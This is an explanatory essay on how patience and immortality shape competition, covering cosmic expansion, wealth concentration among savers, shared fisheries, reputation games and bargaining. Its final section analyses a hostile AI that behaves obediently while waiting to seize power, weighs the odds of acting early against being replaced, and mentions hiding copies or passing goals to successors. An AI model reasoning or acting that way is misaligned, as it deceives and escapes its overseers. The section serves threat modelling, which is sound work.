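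They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable.

Rivals also increase the loss from delay. Suppose two civilisations that set out now at the same speed would meet in a billion years. If one leaves 10 million years late, their meeting point shifts towards it by half the distance the other covers in that time. With such rivals on every side, and ignoring cosmic expansion, the late starter loses 1.5 per cent of its eventual volume. Cosmic expansion alone would reduce that volume by 0.2 per cent. With rivals, a delay of about 7 million years is enough to lose 1 per cent, compared with 50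 million without them, so safety still justifies a long wait, but a much shorter one.

The civilisation cannot count on seeing its rivals in time. Ord calculates that a rival expanding at half the speed of light will have covered half the distance to the civilisation by the time light from the start of its expansion arrives. The rival could also delay any activity that would be visible from a distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty-looking sky does not rule out quiet expansion by machines.

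Sandberg and colleagues accept that a sleeping civilisation would need to leave machines to guard its territory and stop newcomers from launching their own probes. Defenders have more equipment nearby, but attackers can concentrate forces from a wide area on one point. A defender could make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy its own stores. Cosmic expansion would eventually carry the two sides out of each other's reach. Aestivation therefore postpones only the use of resources, and the civilisation still has to claim them early, as with any stock that nobody can reserve.

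### If dark energy is fading

These timetables assume that dark energy stays constant. Lea reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) that the acceleration continues. But a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars adds to the evidence that dark energy changes over time (Lea, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, 2026).

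Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, discusses measurements from DESI, an instrument that maps galaxies. In the best fits to DESI's first year of data combined with other observations, dark energy weakened by about 10 per cent in the recent past. That result almost disappears without the data on 194 nearby exploding stars. But three years of DESI data, combined with measurements of the background radiation, favour changing dark energy even when no exploding stars are included.

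If dark energy weakens enough to become negative, the universe will stop expanding and collapse. Gialamas finds a 93.8 per cent probability of this in one model, given its starting assumptions, although the universe does not collapse in the version that best fits the data. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls collapse a remote possibility and endless expansion the conventional view.

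Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, use a different model. With its best-fitting values, expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in about 20 billion. Distances grow by only 69 per cent before they start to shrink, so the background radiation never gets colder than about 1.6 kelvin. Even on Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning, waiting would then allow only 1.7 times as much computation per joule, and a civilisation that slept for a trillion years would never wake. One that kept watch would see the expansion stop and still have about 8 billion years to use the energy it had saved.

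## A patient saver and a shared fishery: competing for resources

A civilisation with rivals can lose the galaxies it leaves unclaimed, but acting early is not always the best response to competition. The most patient party tends to end up with nearly everything if each party can keep what it saves. When several parties can draw on the same stock, though, even patient ones take a lot early. In the cases below, nothing can destroy the agents, except in models where people can die, but others may be able to take what the agents own or want.

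### Ramsey's two classes

At the end of his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey guessed that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Two savers show how this could happen. They start with equal wealth, earn the same return and live on their savings forever. Each gets utility $\ln c$ from spending $c$ in a year, so each doubling of its spending adds the same amount. One has a yearly discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the other has 0.96. With this utility, a saver does best to spend the fraction $1-\gamma$ of its wealth each year and keep the rest, whatever the return. If $R$ is 1 plus the return, wealth is multiplied by $\gamma R$ each year, and after $t$ years the patient saver's wealth, divided by the other's, is

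$$\left(\frac{0.99R}{0.96R}\right)^t = 1.03125^t.$$

The patient saver's share of the total does not depend on the return. It is 58 per cent after 10 years, 82 per cent after 50, and about 96 per cent after 100.

At a return of 5 per cent, the other saver's wealth still grows by 0.8 per cent a year, while the patient saver's grows by 4 per cent. But the return on capital usually falls as an economy accumulates more of it. The patient saver keeps accumulating until the return falls to about 1 per cent, and by then the other saver is losing 3 per cent of its wealth every year.

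In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of Ramsey's guess for households that earn wages and cannot borrow. In his model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. His proof left open whether the economy would reach that state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does if time is continuous, as it was in Ramsey's paper, and one household is more patient than all the others. That household owns all the capital after some finite date, and wages, returns and consumption then converge to Becker's steady state.

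The impatient saver in the example never spends all its savings because it has no wage, but a household with a wage can. Suppose the household's discount factor is 0.96, its savings are worth ten years' wages and the return is about 1 per cent. It does best to spend about twice its wage in the first year, then cut its spending by 3 per cent a year until its savings run out by the end of the 23rd year.

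Borrowing makes the outcome harsher for less patient households. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 result by Truman Bewley, who let households borrow against all their future earnings. The less patient ones eventually consume nothing because all their earnings go to creditors, and the repayments never end because the households never die. Parastaev and Shananin (2024), in *The Gini Index and the Ramsey's Conjecture on Social Stratification*, also prove Ramsey's conjecture for a population that can take out consumer loans but must repay them.

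### What breaks up a fortune

The result is less robust than the simple example suggests. If households make one decision per period, as in Becker's model, the less patient ones must keep returning to zero wealth but need not stay there. Becker (2006), in *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents*, reports an example by Michael Stern in which their wealth does not converge to zero. Mitra and Sorger describe another example, in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Wages and returns can swing from one period to the next in such models, so even an impatient household may save in a good period for a bad one.

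New arrivals can also prevent total concentration. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a stream of undying newcomers who own nothing and whom existing agents ignore in their plans. Capital per head then stays constant only if existing agents keep accumulating wealth, which they do only if the return stays above the level at which the most patient would stop accumulating. If the return is high enough, less patient agents save too. In this model, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can shift an economy where the most patient own everything to one where others also hold capital.

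The exception that matters most for undying agents is death. In the model of Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, everybody faces the same chance $d$ of dying in each period and leaves everything to an heir whose patience is random. At a constant return, a person's wealth grows only if

$$\gamma(1-d)R > 1.$$

With a 5 per cent return and a 2 per cent chance of death, a mortal saver needs a discount factor above 0.972 to accumulate wealth. A mortal with a factor of 0.96 therefore runs down its savings, whereas an undying agent with the same factor and return would add to its own. Even a very patient mortal's fortune eventually passes to an heir who spends it. Andolfatto and Redekop assume that only a finite lifespan stops patient people from accumulating indefinitely, so an undying owner whose patience never changed would remove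 the main way wealth spreads in their model.

Andolfatto and Redekop contrast this with an older model by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, in which people grow less patient as they grow richer. People with the same preferences then end up equally rich, however unequal they were at the start. This growing impatience would also restrain a saver who never dies, but Andolfatto and Redekop see no sign that people who have built up wealth start to accumulate less.

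A perpetual fund is only partly an example of an owner whose patience never changes, because its trustees die and their successors may prefer to spend. Carnegie wanted future trustees to have wide latitude, which left them free to do so. A strict charter can instead hold trustees to a spending rule.

Taxes may narrow the gap between the savers less than one would expect. A yearly tax at the same rate on both savers' wealth cancels out of the ratio, just as the return does. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, similarly find that a flat tax on income from capital, shared out equally, narrows the gap in incomes without changing the economy's long-run growth rate, which still depends on the discount factor of the most patient. To stop the patient saver in the example from pulling further ahead, a government would have to tax that saver's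 wealth at about 3 per cent a year and leave the other saver untaxed.

Expropriation has a similar effect if it threatens only large fortunes. A 3 per cent yearly chance of losing everything lowers the patient saver's effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.96, so the saver spends as fast as its rival. At that risk, its chance of keeping the fortune for a century is less than one in 20.

The law has also directly limited how long trusts can tie up private fortunes. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, a trust could delay someone's ownership for at most 21 years after the death of a person alive when the trust began. In 1800 the British Parliament limited how long a trust could accumulate income, after the banker Peter Thellusson left most of his fortune to grow for generations. English law now lets most new trusts run for up to 125 years, and South Dakota and some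 other American states have abolished the limit on duration.

Charities can last forever, but American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that does so keeps 95 per cent, like a saver with a discount factor of 0.95. It will fall behind the saver with a discount factor of 0.96 if both earn the same return, however patient its trustees are.

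### Does the less patient agent lose?

An agent that discounts may eventually lose out to one that discounts less. *Ramsey's Conjecture of Social Stratification as Fisher's Selection Principle* treats this process as natural selection among households, in which the most frugal are the fittest. Stefanski and Trew (2019) argue that selection also works through family size, because patient people have more children and tend to pass their patience on. They argue that this helps to explain why safe interest rates have fallen over thousands of years. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* uses large international surveys to show that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses and build up foreign assets. This fits Ramsey's conjecture that the most patient households end up owning all the capital, although no country has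 come close to doing so.

The impatient saver loses its share of wealth, but it spends more than its rival in each of the first 46 years, the years it cares about most. If it copied the patient saver's spending rule, it would keep half the wealth forever, but by its own preferences that would be as bad as spending 48 per cent less in every year. It has no reason to switch unless wealth also brings something else it wants, such as safety from the richer saver.

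Patience alone doesn't determine whose wealth grows faster, either. The wealth of an agent with a discount factor of 0.96 grows as fast as that of one at 0.99 if it earns 8.3 per cent when the other earns 5. The savers' utility functions also matter. Suppose the patient saver's utility is $-1/c$ instead of $\ln c$, so it cares more about spending evenly over time. If it expects to be much richer later, it spends more now, and at any return above about 7.4 per cent its wealth grows more slowly than the impatient saver's. This exception disappears if accumulation pushes the return below that level.

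At the other extreme, a saver with logarithmic utility and no discounting would spend a fraction $1-1=0$ of its wealth. It would outgrow every rival but, like the owner of the ever-improving wine, never enjoy any of that wealth.

The claim therefore holds for agents that differ only in patience, earn the same return, never change and can keep what they save. If they can't keep what they save, the less patient agent can end up with more.

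### Who owns the mine

Borissov and Pakhnin study less secure property using a stock of oil or coal that people can divide into parcels and extract at no cost. If the parcels are private, the most patient people end up owning them all, and each year they extract the fraction $1-\gamma$ of what remains, where $\gamma$ is their discount factor. If the government holds the stock and shares the income equally, people vote on how much to extract. Each voter wants the fraction $1-\gamma$ for their own $\gamma$, so the voter with the median discount factor decides.

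If the highest discount factor is 0.99 and the median is 0.96, private owners extract 1 per cent a year and voters choose 4 per cent. After 50 years, 61 per cent of the stock is left under private ownership and 13 per cent under public ownership. Slower extraction also gives the economy a higher long-run growth rate.

But private ownership makes incomes more unequal. Borissov and Pakhnin assume that great inequality causes unrest, which makes people less confident of keeping what they have. This insecurity, measured by $p$, lowers everybody's discount factor from $\gamma$ to $(1-p)\gamma$. If $p$ is 0.05 under private ownership and 0 under public ownership, the private owners now extract 6 per cent a year, faster than the voters do, even though the owners' underlying patience hasn't changed. Private owners extract faster than voters whenever $p$ under private ownership is above about 0.03.

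Their model leaves out stocks that nobody can divide, such as an oil reservoir that lies under several owners' land. An owner can secure that oil only by pumping it out before the others do.

### Two fleets and one stock of fish

Fish in shared waters are an open-access resource, meaning that several parties can draw on the stock and none can reserve any of it. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two fleets that fish the same stock year after year. Let $x$ be the stock as a fraction of its natural size when nobody fishes. If the fleets leave $y$ in the water, it grows to $y^a$ by the next year, with $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=0.5$, for example, 0.25 left in the water grows to 0.5. The fleets are identical, get utility $\ln c$ from a catch of $c$, and discount future utility by a factor of $\gamma$ per year.

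Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, work through the solution. If the fleets take fixed shares of the stock, 1 per cent more fish this season means about $a$ per cent more next season, $a^2$ per cent more the season after, and so on. Logarithmic utility depends on proportional changes, so the discounted weight on $\ln x$ is

$$1+a\gamma+(a\gamma)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-a\gamma}.$$

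Anyone who has $z$ fish available and catches $c$ of them therefore chooses $c$ to maximise

$$\ln c+\frac{a\gamma}{1-a\gamma}\ln(z-c).$$

The best choice is to catch $(1-a\gamma)z$ and leave $a\gamma z$. For a joint owner of both fleets, $z$ is the whole stock, so the owner leaves a share $a\gamma$ of it.

A rival fleet can count only on what the other fleet does not take. If each takes the share $\lambda$ of the stock, then $z=(1-\lambda)x$ and

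$$\lambda=(1-a\gamma)(1-\lambda),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-a\gamma}{2-a\gamma}.$$

Together they leave

$$1-2\lambda=\frac{a\gamma}{2-a\gamma}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.98$, the joint owner leaves 49 per cent of the fish and the rivals leave 32 per cent. Each rival starts with a bigger catch than it would under joint ownership, but the stock then shrinks. Once the stock settles, each rival catches 12 per cent less every year than it would if they shared the joint owner's catch.

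The same calculation works for any number of identical fleets. In the table, the catch is the yearly total for all fleets once the stock has settled, as a percentage of the natural stock.

| Fleets | Share left with $\gamma=0.98$ | Share left without discounting | Total catch with $\gamma=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or joint owners | 49% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% | 14% |
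| 10 | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Even fleets that barely discount the future would race to catch fish, because the others will catch part of whatever each one leaves. Two rivals with a discount factor of 0.98 fish as hard as a sole owner with a factor of 0.65.

Competition can determine whether the stock survives. If the stock instead grows at a fixed rate of, say, 3 per cent a year whatever its size, a joint owner with $\gamma=0.98$ catches 2 per cent of it each year and it grows forever, but two rivals with the same discount factor catch nearly 4 per cent between them and it shrinks towards zero.

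A stock that grows at a fixed rate is also a good model of a bank account, so it allows a direct comparison with the two savers. Suppose they put all their wealth into one account from which either can withdraw. In equilibrium, the patient saver withdraws about 1 per cent of the balance each year and the other withdraws about 4 per cent. The patient saver's spending overtook the other's after 46 years when they had separate accounts, but it never does with a joint account, because either saver can withdraw what the patient one leaves. At a 5 per cent return, the joint balance slowly shrinks, although each saver's separate account would have grown.

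*Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) models two countries that share a resource and whose demand for it grows at different rates. A country takes less today if it expects its own demand to grow, so as to have more later, but takes more if it expects its rival's demand to grow, because it foresees that less will be left. If the two countries cooperated, both would take less today when they expected either country's demand to grow.

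### Restraint under threat

The two fleets can end the race by committing in advance. Amir and Nannerup show that if each fleet fixes its whole schedule of future catches at the start, the two leave exactly as many fish as a joint owner would. Each fleet then knows that if it leaves an extra fish, the other will not catch more because of it. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask each fleet to submit a plan and then enforce it. No fleet gains by departing from its plan once the others are bound to theirs. The result depends on a predictable stock, and on fleets that do not also affect each other through the price of fish.

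Rivals that live forever may be able to share a fishery without a regulator. In Levhari and Mirman's model, each fleet responds only to the size of the stock and ignores the other's past behavior. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets the fleets respond to that behavior too. Each takes half of what a joint owner would catch as long as the other does the same. If either takes more, both return permanently to the fish war. The threat is credible because when one fleet fishes at the fish-war rate, the other's best reply is to do the same.

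With $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.98$, each fleet's agreed share is 25.5 per cent of the stock. A fleet that cheats does best by taking 38 per cent. If the other fleet forgave it, the gain would be equivalent to a 12 per cent larger catch in one year. If the other fleet carries out its threat, the cheat loses the equivalent of 11 per cent of its catch in every later year. Patience alone did almost nothing to slow the race, but it makes this threat effective. A patient fleet loses far more by cheating than it gains, and full restraint is possible for any discount factor above about 0.55.

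The threat also works only if the fleets don't know which season will be the last. If they knew, each would catch as much as it could in that season, whatever had happened before. The threat would then fail in the season before it and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier season. It also doesn't work on a fleet that comes for only one season, so a long-lived party that deals with short-lived ones has to rely on something else, such as its reputation.

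Even fleets that never die need to know how much each has caught. If they could see only the stock, a poor season might look like cheating. They may also be too ready to forgive. After a breach, both would gain by ending the fish war and starting again, and a fleet that expects this has less to fear if it cheats. Cave looks for agreements that survive such renegotiation, and concludes that threats can leave everybody better off but that repeated or severe breaches limit how far the parties can cooperate. Amir and Nannerup see the same kind of threat in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. No authority can enforce its quotas, but others, such as Saudi Arabia, have sometimes responded to persistent overproduction by flooding the market.

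### A prize for only one

Threats of this kind work only if there are later rounds in which to punish a cheat, and a race for a single prize has none. Suppose a mining claim is worth 100 units to whoever registers it first, and only the winner pays the registration cost. That cost is 200 units today and falls by a tenth each year.

A party with no rival and a yearly discount factor of 0.98 should wait 24 years, until the claim costs 16 units. Claiming then is worth about 52 units to it now. Without discounting, it would wait forever, because the cost never stops falling.

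With two rivals, neither can wait that long. If one plans to register after 24 years, the other does better to register just before. The first should then move earlier still, and so on, until they reach the date when the cost falls to 100. At that date, after about six and a half years, the winner gains nothing. The date does not depend on the parties' discount factors. A rival can therefore create a deadline even for an agent that does not discount and would otherwise never act.

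Secure property rights would make patience valuable again. If a court tossed a coin today for the sole right to register the claim and enforced the result, the winner could wait the full 24 years. Each party's chance of winning would be worth about 26 units before the toss, whereas the race leaves both with nothing.

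## A firm that outlives the people it deals with

Two fleets that share a fishery indefinitely can keep each other honest because each can punish the other in later seasons. A customer who buys only once can't punish a firm this way, but the firm may still profit from honesty because later customers may hear how it treated earlier ones. Game theorists call the firm a long-run player, since it takes part in every round, and the customers short-run players, since each takes part only once. The firm here does not age, but it can fail, and its discount factor includes that risk unless an example treats the risk separately.

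### What a good name is worth

*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) describes a firm that sells to an endless line of customers, one per round. In each round, the firm chooses how much effort to put in, and the customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product without seeing that effort. Later customers learn what it was.

| | Customer buys the expensive product | Customer buys the cheap product |
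|---|---|---|
| High effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Whatever the customer buys, the firm earns 1 unit more from low effort than from high effort. A customer who expects low effort buys the cheap product, and the firm gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the expensive product and the firm would get 2.

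Repeating the game makes this better outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Customers might trust the firm until its first lapse, or never trust it, in which case it has no reason to earn their trust. Under this "folk theorem", a patient firm could end up with almost any payoff between 1 and 2. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts the theorem with a 1989 result that rules out the bad outcomes.

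Suppose customers think there is some chance, however small, that the firm will always make high effort. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove that the firm's payoff in every equilibrium then exceeds a bound. As the firm's discount factor approaches 1, this bound approaches what the firm would earn if it could bind itself to high effort.

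The proof works by counting surprises. Let $p$ be a customer's belief that the firm is the always-honest kind. Let $q$ be the chance of high effort that the customer expects this time, including the chance that an ordinary firm will make it. The customer refuses the expensive product only if $q$ is 1/2 or less. If the firm then makes high effort anyway, Bayes's rule raises the next customer's belief to

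$$\frac{p}{q}\ge 2p.$$

So every surprised customer at least doubles the firm's reputation. If customers start with a belief of 1 per cent, it rises to at least 2 per cent after one surprise, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. At 64 per cent they expect high effort more often than not and buy the expensive product. A firm that always puts in high effort can therefore meet at most six customers who refuse. Sales between refusals do not undo its progress, because high effort never lowers the belief.

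In the worst case, all six come first, and the firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later customers carry $0.99^6$ of the weight, or about 94 per cent, so the firm averages at least 1.88 a round. Even if customers began with a belief of one in a million, at most 19 could refuse, and the later customers would still carry 83 per cent of the weight. But with a belief of 1 per cent and a discount factor below about 0.89, the guaranteed average is below the 1 unit a round that the firm can always get by making low effort.

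The discount factor here applies from one customer to the next, not from year to year. If a company has the ten-year half-life of listed companies and discounts future payoffs only for the risk of not surviving to receive them, six bad rounds lose it about 34 per cent of the total weight when it signs one contract a year. With one customer a day, it loses only about 0.1 per cent. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the 1989 result depends on the firm expecting, with high probability, to play very many rounds. A firm that maximised its long-run average reward would lose nothing from six bad rounds.

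Later customers must also be able to see the firm's effort after an earlier customer has refused to trust it. In this example they can, because the distrustful customer still buys something. If distrustful customers bought nothing, the firm could not surprise anyone.

### How well the firm has to behave

The bound protects the firm's payoff but does not guarantee customers good service. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, derive a formula for the minimum share of rounds in which a patient firm makes high effort in equilibrium. For the game in the table, that minimum is one third. Customers then buy the expensive product in two thirds of rounds, and the firm makes high effort in half of those. In the remaining third of rounds, customers buy the cheap product and get low effort. The firm still averages 2 units a round, as it would with constant high effort, but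 customers average 1.33 instead of 3.

Li and Pei conclude that a government could improve the worst case by taxing the expensive product or subsidising the cheap one. A tax worth 0.6 units to the customer would raise the confidence customers need from 50 to 80 per cent. The firm would then have to exert high effort at least two thirds of the time.

An undying firm may benefit from a good reputation even when its customers forget, or die without passing on what they know. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) assumes that each customer sees how often the seller made high effort in the last $K$ rounds, but not in what order, and that effort costs the seller less when the customer trusts it. Even if $K$ is 1, a patient seller can secure the payoff it would get by committing in advance.

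Customers, however, can be sure of good service only if $K$ is small enough. With $K=10$, for example, the seller might make low effort in every tenth round. A customer who sees one lapse in ten knows that the seller is not the always-honest kind, but puts the chance of another lapse at only about 10 per cent and buys anyway, so the seller loses no sale. When the record covers only a few rounds, one lapse is a larger share of it, and customers have more reason not to buy.

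### A long life without matching patience

In Levine and Fudenberg's bound, as with the blackbird and the hawk, a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step has the same effect as discounting the future by 1 per cent per step. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) describes a market in which the two have different effects, because the firm's chance of surviving also affects what customers believe about the firm.

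Pei writes the discount factor as

$$\delta=\hat\delta\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the firm's patience and $\bar\delta$ its chance of surviving to the next round. Some firms are honest. They always supply high quality and never delete a review. The rest are opportunistic, and can supply low quality and then delete the bad review at a cost $c$, which is less than the cost of high quality. Customers see the reviews that remain, but not how many the firm has deleted or how old the firm is. A trusted firm that supplies high quality earns 1 unit a round, and an untrusted one that supplies low quality earns 0.

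With patience held fixed, a long enough expected life reduces an opportunistic firm's average payoff in every equilibrium to at most

$$\frac{(1-\delta)c}{\delta}.$$

If $\hat\delta$ is 0.99 and a deletion costs 0.1, this comes to about 0.001 units a round. An honest firm with the same costs does no better. The result holds even if opportunistic firms are rare, though the rarer they are, the longer the expected life may have to be.

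Customers can judge a firm's honesty only by the length of its good record, and they expect a long-lived honest firm to have a long record. If firms have a 1 per cent chance of closing in each round, about one honest firm in ten has fewer than ten reviews, compared with about one in a thousand if the chance is 0.01 per cent. A customer who sees nine good reviews therefore has more reason to suspect that the firm has deleted the others where closure is rarer. The number of good reviews a firm needs to win full trust grows in proportion to its expected lifespan.

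An opportunistic firm's patience limits how long it will spend earning trust. It can always supply low quality, delete the review and keep its current reputation, so it supplies high quality only if one more good review improves its prospects by enough to cover the cost. Because its prospects can improve only so far, the longest time it will spend earning trust is proportional to $1/(1-\delta)$. As the chance of closing falls towards zero with patience fixed, this limit stays the same, but the time needed to earn trust keeps growing.

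Eventually the required climb becomes too long. In the remaining equilibria, the opportunistic firm sometimes supplies low quality at the start and leaves the bad review up, and then nobody trusts it again. A firm willing to do this cannot have much to lose. If patience rises in step with expected lifespan, reputation fails in this way only when honest firms are scarce enough.

An honest firm could show only its last ten reviews so that a young firm's short record looks less suspicious. Pei proves that if firms live long enough, no such policy lets an opportunistic firm earn more than it could if nobody disclosed anything. Hiding part of the record helps only where honest firms are so common that customers would buy without any information.

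The result depends on the firm being able to delete reviews easily and on customers not knowing its age. If customers knew how many sales the firm had made, they could work out how many reviews were missing. Deletion is at least plausible in real markets. Pei cites a study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis in which 99.3 per cent of reviews on eBay were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. Sellers may have removed bad reviews, but unhappy buyers may also never have written them.

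### Bargaining with a mortal

A firm that bargains with one person over one thing has no later customers to impress, but it may still gain from its patience. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns to propose how to divide a prize. Either can refuse and make a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that the outcome depends on how patient each side is.

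Let the firm's discount factor per round be $\delta_1$ and the person's $\delta_2$. Let $x$ be the firm's share when the firm proposes, and $y$ the person's share when the person proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting for its own turn:

$$1-x=\delta_2y,\qquad 1-y=\delta_1x.$$

Solving these gives the share of a firm that proposes first:

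$$x=\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

With discount factors of 0.99 for the firm and 0.95 for the person, $x$ is 0.84. The person accepts 16 units out of 100, because refusing would bring 16.8 one round later, which is worth 16 now. The order of proposals matters little, since the firm would still get 83 if the person made the first offer. The two agree at once, so the firm benefits from being able to wait without actually waiting.

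As the firm's discount factor approaches 1, its share approaches the whole prize. If waiting instead costs each side a fixed sum per round, a firm that proposes first takes everything if its cost is even slightly lower than the person's.

An outside offer helps the person only if it exceeds what the firm would have paid anyway. An offer of 10 units makes no difference, because the person can already get 16, but an offer of 30 forces the firm to pay 30.

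The chance that the person will die is different from impatience, so it does not by itself show that an undying firm gets 84 per cent. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish two reasons to reach agreement, a dislike of delay and a risk that the negotiations will break down. If the person's death ends the negotiations, the firm's position depends on what it receives when that happens.

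Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.99 per round, and the person also has a 4 per cent chance of dying before the next round. The person's overall discount factor is then about 0.95. The table shows the firm's share when it proposes first and both sides are risk-neutral.

| If the person dies before they agree | Firm's share |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets the prize | 51% |
| An heir takes over, and the person values the heir's gains as their own | 50% |
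| An heir takes over, and the person does not care about the heir | 84% |
| The firm gets the whole prize | 90% |

If the prize is lost when the person dies, delay is as risky for the firm as for the person. Both have a discount factor of 0.95, and the firm gets slightly more than half only because it proposes first. If the person proposed first, the firm would get 49 per cent. The firm gets the original 84 per cent when it can continue bargaining with an heir the person doesn't care about.

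In the last row, the firm can refuse every offer and collect the prize when the person dies. Waiting is worth about 80 units to it now. The two sides therefore bargain over the other 20 and split them about equally, which gives the firm 90. If the firm did not dislike delay at all, waiting would be worth the full 100 and the person would get nothing.

In a French *viager* sale, the owner's death can hurt the buyer before they sign and benefit the buyer afterward. The buyer pays an elderly owner a sum of money and then an annuity until the owner dies. The owner usually stays in the home until then, when the buyer takes possession. If the owner dies before they sign, the home goes to heirs and the deal could end, so the buyer gains little by threatening to wait. The owner's age still affects the price, because an older owner will probably collect fewer payments.

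After the owner and buyer sign, the buyer gets the home when the owner dies. Suppose the owner moves to a nursing home and can no longer use the property, but keeps a personal right to live there. The buyer needs the owner's agreement to take possession early. Because the buyer will get the home later even without a deal, the buyer can hold out for most of the gain from early possession. Many contracts prevent this by fixing in advance how much the annuity will rise if the owner leaves early.

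French law also voids the contract if the owner is already ill at signing and dies of that illness within twenty days. This removes the most obvious way to profit from someone's imminent death.

Someone who buys a home that they can take over only when the seller dies may die first. In 1965 the notary André-François Raffray, who was 47, agreed to pay 90-year-old Jeanne Calment 2,500 francs a month until her death, when he would get her flat in Arles. He died in 1995, and his widow kept paying until Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122. The couple paid more than twice what the flat was worth. A company without a finite lifespan would also have lost money on Calment, but it would have been there to take the flat and could have spread the risk over hundreds of other sellers.

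### When to wait and when to hurry

When a person stands in the way of something an undying agent wants, the agent may be able to wait for the person to die instead of paying. Suppose a firm needs one last house for a development worth 100 units, and will get the house free when its owner dies. If the owner has a 5 per cent yearly risk of death and the firm discounts by 1 per cent a year, waiting is worth $100\times5/(5+1)$, or about 83 units, so the firm should wait if the owner asks for more than about 17. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, it should wait if the owner asks for more than about 2.

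Waiting works only if the obstacle disappears when the person dies. An heir may also refuse to sell. A lobbyist can outlast a hostile minister but not a ministry, because somebody else fills the post. Waiting may also look bad to the firm's other customers. People may refuse to deal with a company known to profit from deaths, and the reputation it loses could be worth more than the house.

When the agent wants something that only a living person can give, the agent's deadline is that person's death. In the European Union, copyright usually ends 70 years after the author's death, so an undying publisher that is in no hurry can wait and print the novels without paying for the rights. But if it wants the author to finish a trilogy or approve a new edition, it has to ask while the author is alive, because an heir can sell the rights but cannot give the author's own consent.

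Knowledge that nobody has written down creates the same urgency. Suppose an undying historian wants to interview two witnesses, and each interview takes a year. If what witness A knows is worth $A$ and the yearly risk of losing it is $h_A$, interviewing A second means an expected loss of $h_AA$. The historian should start with whichever witness has the larger expected loss. If one witness is 90 with a yearly risk of 15 per cent and the other is 30 with a risk of 0.15 per cent, the historian should see the older one first unless the younger one's knowledge is worth more than 100 times as much. Choosing the wrong order may lose most of the evidence. Witnesses can also lose their memories before they die, which leaves less time to interview them.

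Friendship differs from an interview because its value comes mostly from time spent together. An undying agent that waits ten years to befriend someone with 30 years left loses about a third of the friendship, even if that person lives all 30. Although the agent can keep making other friends forever, they won't restore the ten years it lost with this one.

### Could a hostile AI wait for decades?

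An AI whose goals conflict with people's might try to outwait them. It doesn't age, and if it also doesn't discount the future, it loses little by being useful and obedient until people depend on it. The engineers who distrusted it will retire and die. Even if it wants the resources of distant galaxies, it would lose almost none of them by waiting a few decades.

A good record would not settle whether an AI is friendly. High effort doubled the firm's reputation because customers had expected low effort at least half the time. If people expect a hostile AI to behave exactly as well as a friendly one while it waits, then $q$ is 1 and, by Bayes's rule, even thirty years of good behaviour would not change their belief. They would have to learn about its goals in other ways, such as examining how it works inside or testing it in situations where it believes it no longer gains by waiting.

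But waiting is also dangerous for the AI. Its developers may retrain it, replace it or discover its goals. Another AI with different goals may act first. Suppose that an attempt to seize power would have a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 50 per cent chance in 20 years. The AI should wait only if it has at least a one in five chance of still being able to act on the same goals by then. That requires the risk of losing this ability to be less than about 8 per cent a year. If the risk is 30 per cent a year, the AI's chance of keeping the ability for 20 years is less than one in a thousand.

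AI companies often replace a model within a year or two. An AI that could neither hide a copy of itself nor pass on its goals would therefore have a short effective horizon, even though it does not age. If its successors shared its goals, it would not need to survive for those goals to be pursued. The argument that a hostile AI would be patient depends on how securely its goals would persist, not just on its agelessness.

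Frequent replacement also creates a risk for people, because it gives a hostile AI a reason to act before it is replaced, even if its chance of success is poor. An early attempt by a weaker system is probably easier to defeat than a later one by a system that runs much of the economy. This is a reason to favour frequent replacement, as long as the early attempt could not do lasting damage.

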